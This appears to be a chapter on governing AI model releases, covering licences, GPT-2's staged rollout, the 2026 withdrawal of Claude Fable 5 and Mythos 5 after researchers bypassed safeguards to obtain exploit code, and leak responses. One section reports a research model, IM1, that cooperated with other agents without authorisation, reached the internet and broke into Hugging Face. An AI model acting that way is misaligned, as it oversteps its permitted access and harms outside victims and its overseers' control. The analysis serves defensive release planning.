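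When someone is in danger, the developer should act without waiting for its own licence procedure. If a fine-tuned model produces sexual images of a real person, the platform and the police can act under laws that apply regardless of the licence. The developer can help by preserving evidence and explaining how the model was altered.

### Whom the terms restrain

Licences can influence people even when a court would not enforce them. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts whether or not they are enforceable. Companies may also comply to avoid a long lawsuit they would probably win. Machine learning researchers tend to take the terms seriously. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on ChatGPT's answers, which Google denied doing.

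The table gives a judgement for each kind of recipient, based on the legal position and the cases above.

| Recipient | What might restrain it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partner with a signed agreement | A negotiated contract, confidentiality and the loss of future access | Strong |
| Established company | Its lawyers, investors and customers | Fairly strong for visible products; weaker for internal use |
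| University researcher | A recorded name, the university's rules and professional norms | Fairly strong |
| Independent programmer | The licence label, if they notice it | Weak |
| Anonymous uploader | The platform's rules | Weak; removal from one site at most |
| Criminal group or foreign army | Almost nothing the developer controls | None |

The recipients at the top of the table are mostly those the developer had least reason to fear. A research-use licence can therefore protect a business quite well, because the developer's likely competitors are established companies with something to lose. It gives much less protection against fraud, harassment or weapons development.

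The same imbalance can make a badly written term harmful. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users to deliberately remove its safety measures and, as Henderson and Lemley point out, has no exception for good-faith research. A careful university may therefore decide not to test how easily the safeguards can be removed, while a criminal removes them anyway. A developer that includes such a ban should expressly permit safety testing and the publication of its results.

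## Staged release, withdrawal and leaks

A licence does little to restrain criminals or foreign armies, so a developer worried about them may prefer to widen access slowly while watching for harm. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. Since then, developers have had to withdraw models after launch, and some models have leaked before their planned release.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI built four versions of GPT-2 and released them from smallest to largest, so that it could use what it learned from each release to decide about the next. The largest came out 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count.

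| 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

The samples published in May included text from the two versions OpenAI was still withholding. Outsiders could therefore start training detectors on that text before the public could use either version.

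Between release stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sort possible attackers into amateurs, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, because amateurs and programmers often plan there in public.

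OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. It thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by the May release. Only a few people had explicit plans, and those discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. By November, people were talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign of anyone writing the code.

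These findings are fairly good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about states, which rarely discuss their plans on forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. If ten groups had secretly misused GPT-2, and each had a 10% chance of leaving a trace on a site OpenAI watched, the chance of OpenAI seeing nothing would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The monitoring also covered only the versions already released, so it could not show what people would do with a larger one.

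### How replication weakened the delay

Delaying a release restricts access only until someone else publishes a similar model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the version OpenAI was withholding.

Some of these groups cooperated. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover also held back their larger models. This cooperation extended the delay until the students at Brown University published their replica, partly to show that replication was feasible.

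OpenAI had made replication easier by describing the model and releasing the smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. The nine-month delay still gave researchers time to study detection and bias. A developer planning a similar delay should estimate how long others will need to catch up, and do the most urgent safety work first.

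### Writing a staging plan

OpenAI's plan to release the largest version of GPT-2 depended on its partners' findings and on how people used the third version, but the plan did not specify how much misuse would stop the release. A fuller plan would have four parts.

The first is the evidence required for the next step. A fixed waiting period is poor evidence because it can pass without anyone testing anything. Commey suggests tying a defender-first release to results such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that could not otherwise install the fixes.

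The developer should also decide in advance what evidence would stop a release, because cancelling will be harder once customers are waiting and the launch has a date.

A review date keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. If the evidence needed to lift the restriction is missing on that date, the developer should keep the model at its current release stage, say what is missing and set a new date.

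Finally, the plan should name who decides. The head of sales has a reason to accept weak evidence, so someone whose pay does not depend on the launch should decide.

The invented voice-cloning company, for example, could reach general hosted access in stages.

| Part of the plan | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Current stage | Hosted access for 200 approved publishers and speech clinics |
| Next stage | Hosted access for anyone who passes the spoken consent check |
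| Evidence that permits it | Outside testers make 300 attempts to clone a voice without consent, and all fail |
| Evidence that stops it | A confirmed fraud that used the service, or a published way around the consent check |
| Review date | Three months after the current stage begins |
| Who decides | The head of safety; only the board can overrule a refusal |

The number 300 has a statistical basis. If attempts succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If all 300 fail, that is fairly strong evidence that the success rate is below 1%, provided the testers are as skilled and persistent as real criminals. The company needs outside testers because the approved publishers and clinics in its first stage have little reason to clone strangers' voices, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence of what the public would do.

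### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The two shared one underlying model but had different safeguards, as did the later 5.2 versions.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

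Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests of whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed.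 If this was the government's only reason, the marginal risk looks too small to justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

The government may have had another reason. Citing one unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's comparison would not address that concern, because it tested only what Fable did in Amazon's report.

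The government let Anthropic restore Mythos first, on 26 June, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that there were adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use it (Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Fable had stronger safeguards but did not return to the public until 1 July. This order makes sense because the government could examine a list of Mythos users, while almost anyone could open a Fable account.

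Before restoring Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well Fable resists other attacks, and Anthropic expects people to keep finding ways around its safeguards.

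### Deciding when a bypass justifies withdrawal

Developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

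By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on the third if it needed little skill. An overall score therefore needs a rule for combining the criteria. A simple average could understate the severity of a bypass that gives a few experts a devastating new ability, or overstate the severity of one that gives millions of people an ability they already have.

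Anthropic says it would start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe bypasses, such as one attackers were already using to devastate power grids. For less severe bypasses, a developer should usually try narrower measures before shutting a model down, such as blocking the technique, switching off one feature or suspending the accounts involved. Anthropic could not follow the June order with narrower measures because it didn't know its users' nationalities. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would create a serious privacy risk, so developers should keep such records mainly for restricted tiers, where they already check identities.

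### GPT-5.6 Sol's approved customers

On the day Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI had planned a wider launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners, roughly 20 according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer.

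In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to limits on access becoming the norm because they keep the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as a short-term step that it expected to lead to wider access within weeks. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI launched Sol more widely in July.

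OpenAI earns money from wide access, so its objection is partly self-interested. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, also complained that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by law and based on technical facts. These objections are strongest on procedure. A company that knows which test its model must pass can work towards passing it, and outsiders can check whether officials treat its competitors the same way.

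The preview let OpenAI find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. It could reveal little about misuse, since 20 trusted customers are unlikely to attack anyone. Evidence about misuse had to come from deliberate attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI had spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching automatically for bypasses that work across many requests.

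### Kimi K3's eleven days

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI moved much faster with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. It opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Some developers skip the hosted stage. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss became downloadable on the day they were announced, according to Commey.

Eleven days is long enough to find obvious faults but too short for much research on social effects, which Solaiman says generally takes at least several weeks. It also leaves little time to prepare defences. Even if Moonshot had given the model only to selected defenders during those days, the fast defenders in the earlier head-start example would have had about a 7% chance of being ready before their adversaries were and before the public release.

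Not everyone could run Kimi K3 as soon as its weights were released. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips, so a small hospital may have to wait for a compressed version or for a company to host it. Commey suggests recording when each release is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published, and when each group can actually use them. The last date shows how much time defenders have.

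Releases like this limit what other developers can achieve by waiting. A company withholding a model because of one dangerous task should test Kimi K3 on that task as soon as the weights are available, rather than at its next review date.

### Stable Diffusion's early escape

In August 2022 Stability AI planned to release the image generator Stable Diffusion to researchers first and to the public soon afterwards. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company told approved researchers that they could get the weights through Hugging Face. About 1,000 researchers received access on 10 August, according to ActuIA. The weights leaked before the public release on 22 August.

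Sources disagree about the exact date of the Stable Diffusion leak. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after hosted access began, while the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, a week after researchers got the weights. The two intervals may start from different events.

Stability AI's restriction of its model to researchers failed. So many outsiders could download a complete copy that leaking it did not require breaking into the company's servers, though it is not clear who leaked it. The leak became visible when users of 4chan, an anonymous forum, began making fake pornographic images of celebrities. Stability AI went ahead with the public release, which included a filter for offensive images. Users could switch the filter off, so even the official version gave limited protection to the people in those pictures.

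The leak shortened the research stage by only a few days, because Stability AI was about to publish the model anyway. The same leak would have done far more damage to a developer that planned to keep its model restricted for years.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a few people in a private chat group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models, about Anthropic's past practices.

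The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, but did not confirm that the access had occurred. It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

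If the reports are right, two controls failed. The contractor's systems gave at least one person access that they could share, and the model's address was predictable. A hard-to-guess address is only an extra obstacle, so the server should also check that each user has permission for that particular model, and alert staff when an account uses a model for the first time. Anthropic seems to have learned of the access from a report, although as the host it was well placed to notice it.

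David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That is plausible, but he also concluded that China must already have the model, which does not follow from a chat group getting in with an insider's help. The group appears to have gained access to the model but not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off.

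### An in-house model that got out by itself

A model can also cause harm outside the company without anyone leaking it. OpenAI linked the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own internal cybersecurity tests, which it had run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI investigated in August and identified the main cause as IM1, a research model that only it could use. Commey summarises the findings as unauthorised cooperation between AI agents, unauthorised internet access and an intrusion into Hugging Face.

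No one outside OpenAI had access to IM1, so restricting access had worked in the usual sense, but the isolation of the test environment failed. The developer should therefore test that isolation before it runs a model with reduced safeguards, and be able to cut the network connection without relying on the agents to stop when asked. It also needs to be able to contact outside victims quickly, because its logs could help them work out what happened.

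### The first steps after a leak

The developer should first find out whether someone has obtained a login, the weights, or both. If only a login was obtained, the developer can revoke it, close the route the intruder used and check the logs for anyone else who used it. The developer should save the logs before changing anything, because closing accounts may delete evidence.

If the weights have leaked, a fast response matters most while few people have copies. The developer can ask websites to remove the weights and use any unique identifier in the file to trace the source. Other partners should check that their copies are secure, since the same attacker may have targeted them. The developer should also notify the suppliers of any training data it holds under an agreement. If the weights count as personal data, the developer may have to inform a privacy regulator and the people affected.

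The developer must then decide whom to warn. Announcing a leak immediately may send more people looking for the file, but keeping it secret leaves potential victims unprepared. If the model can find software flaws, the developer could privately warn the makers of important software on the first day, then make a public statement once it has sent removal requests or journalists have the story.

A leak may also change the case for restricting the model. If anyone can find a copy in minutes, attackers will have it and law-abiding defenders may not, so officially publishing the weights could help defenders more than attackers. If only a small group has the file, publication would greatly increase the number of people who can misuse it. The developer should repeat its marginal-risk assessment, counting the leaked copy among the substitutes, rather than assume that one leak makes all further restriction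 pointless.

| Tier | What the developer can still undo | What it cannot undo | First steps after a leak or break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house only | Stop staff use and shut down agents | Harm already done outside; the theft of a copy | Disconnect the affected systems, save the logs, check whether weights left, warn any victims |
| Vetted partners, hosted | End one partner's access or everyone's | What users have already learned from the model | Revoke logins, close the route, look for others who used it |
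| Vetted partners with copies | Require partners to delete their copies | Copies that someone has passed on | Trace the file, check the other partners' copies, request removal from websites |
| Research-use licence with gated download | Stop new downloads and end licences | Copies already downloaded, including those of honest researchers | Pause the gate, request removal, reassess the model as if it were public |
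| General hosted access | Repair, restrict or withdraw the model for all users | Answers that users have saved | Block stolen accounts, fix the bypass, test the fix with outsiders |
| Open weights | Publish a corrected version and ask users to install it | Any existing copy | If a restricted version or private training data leaked, follow the steps for the tier it came from |
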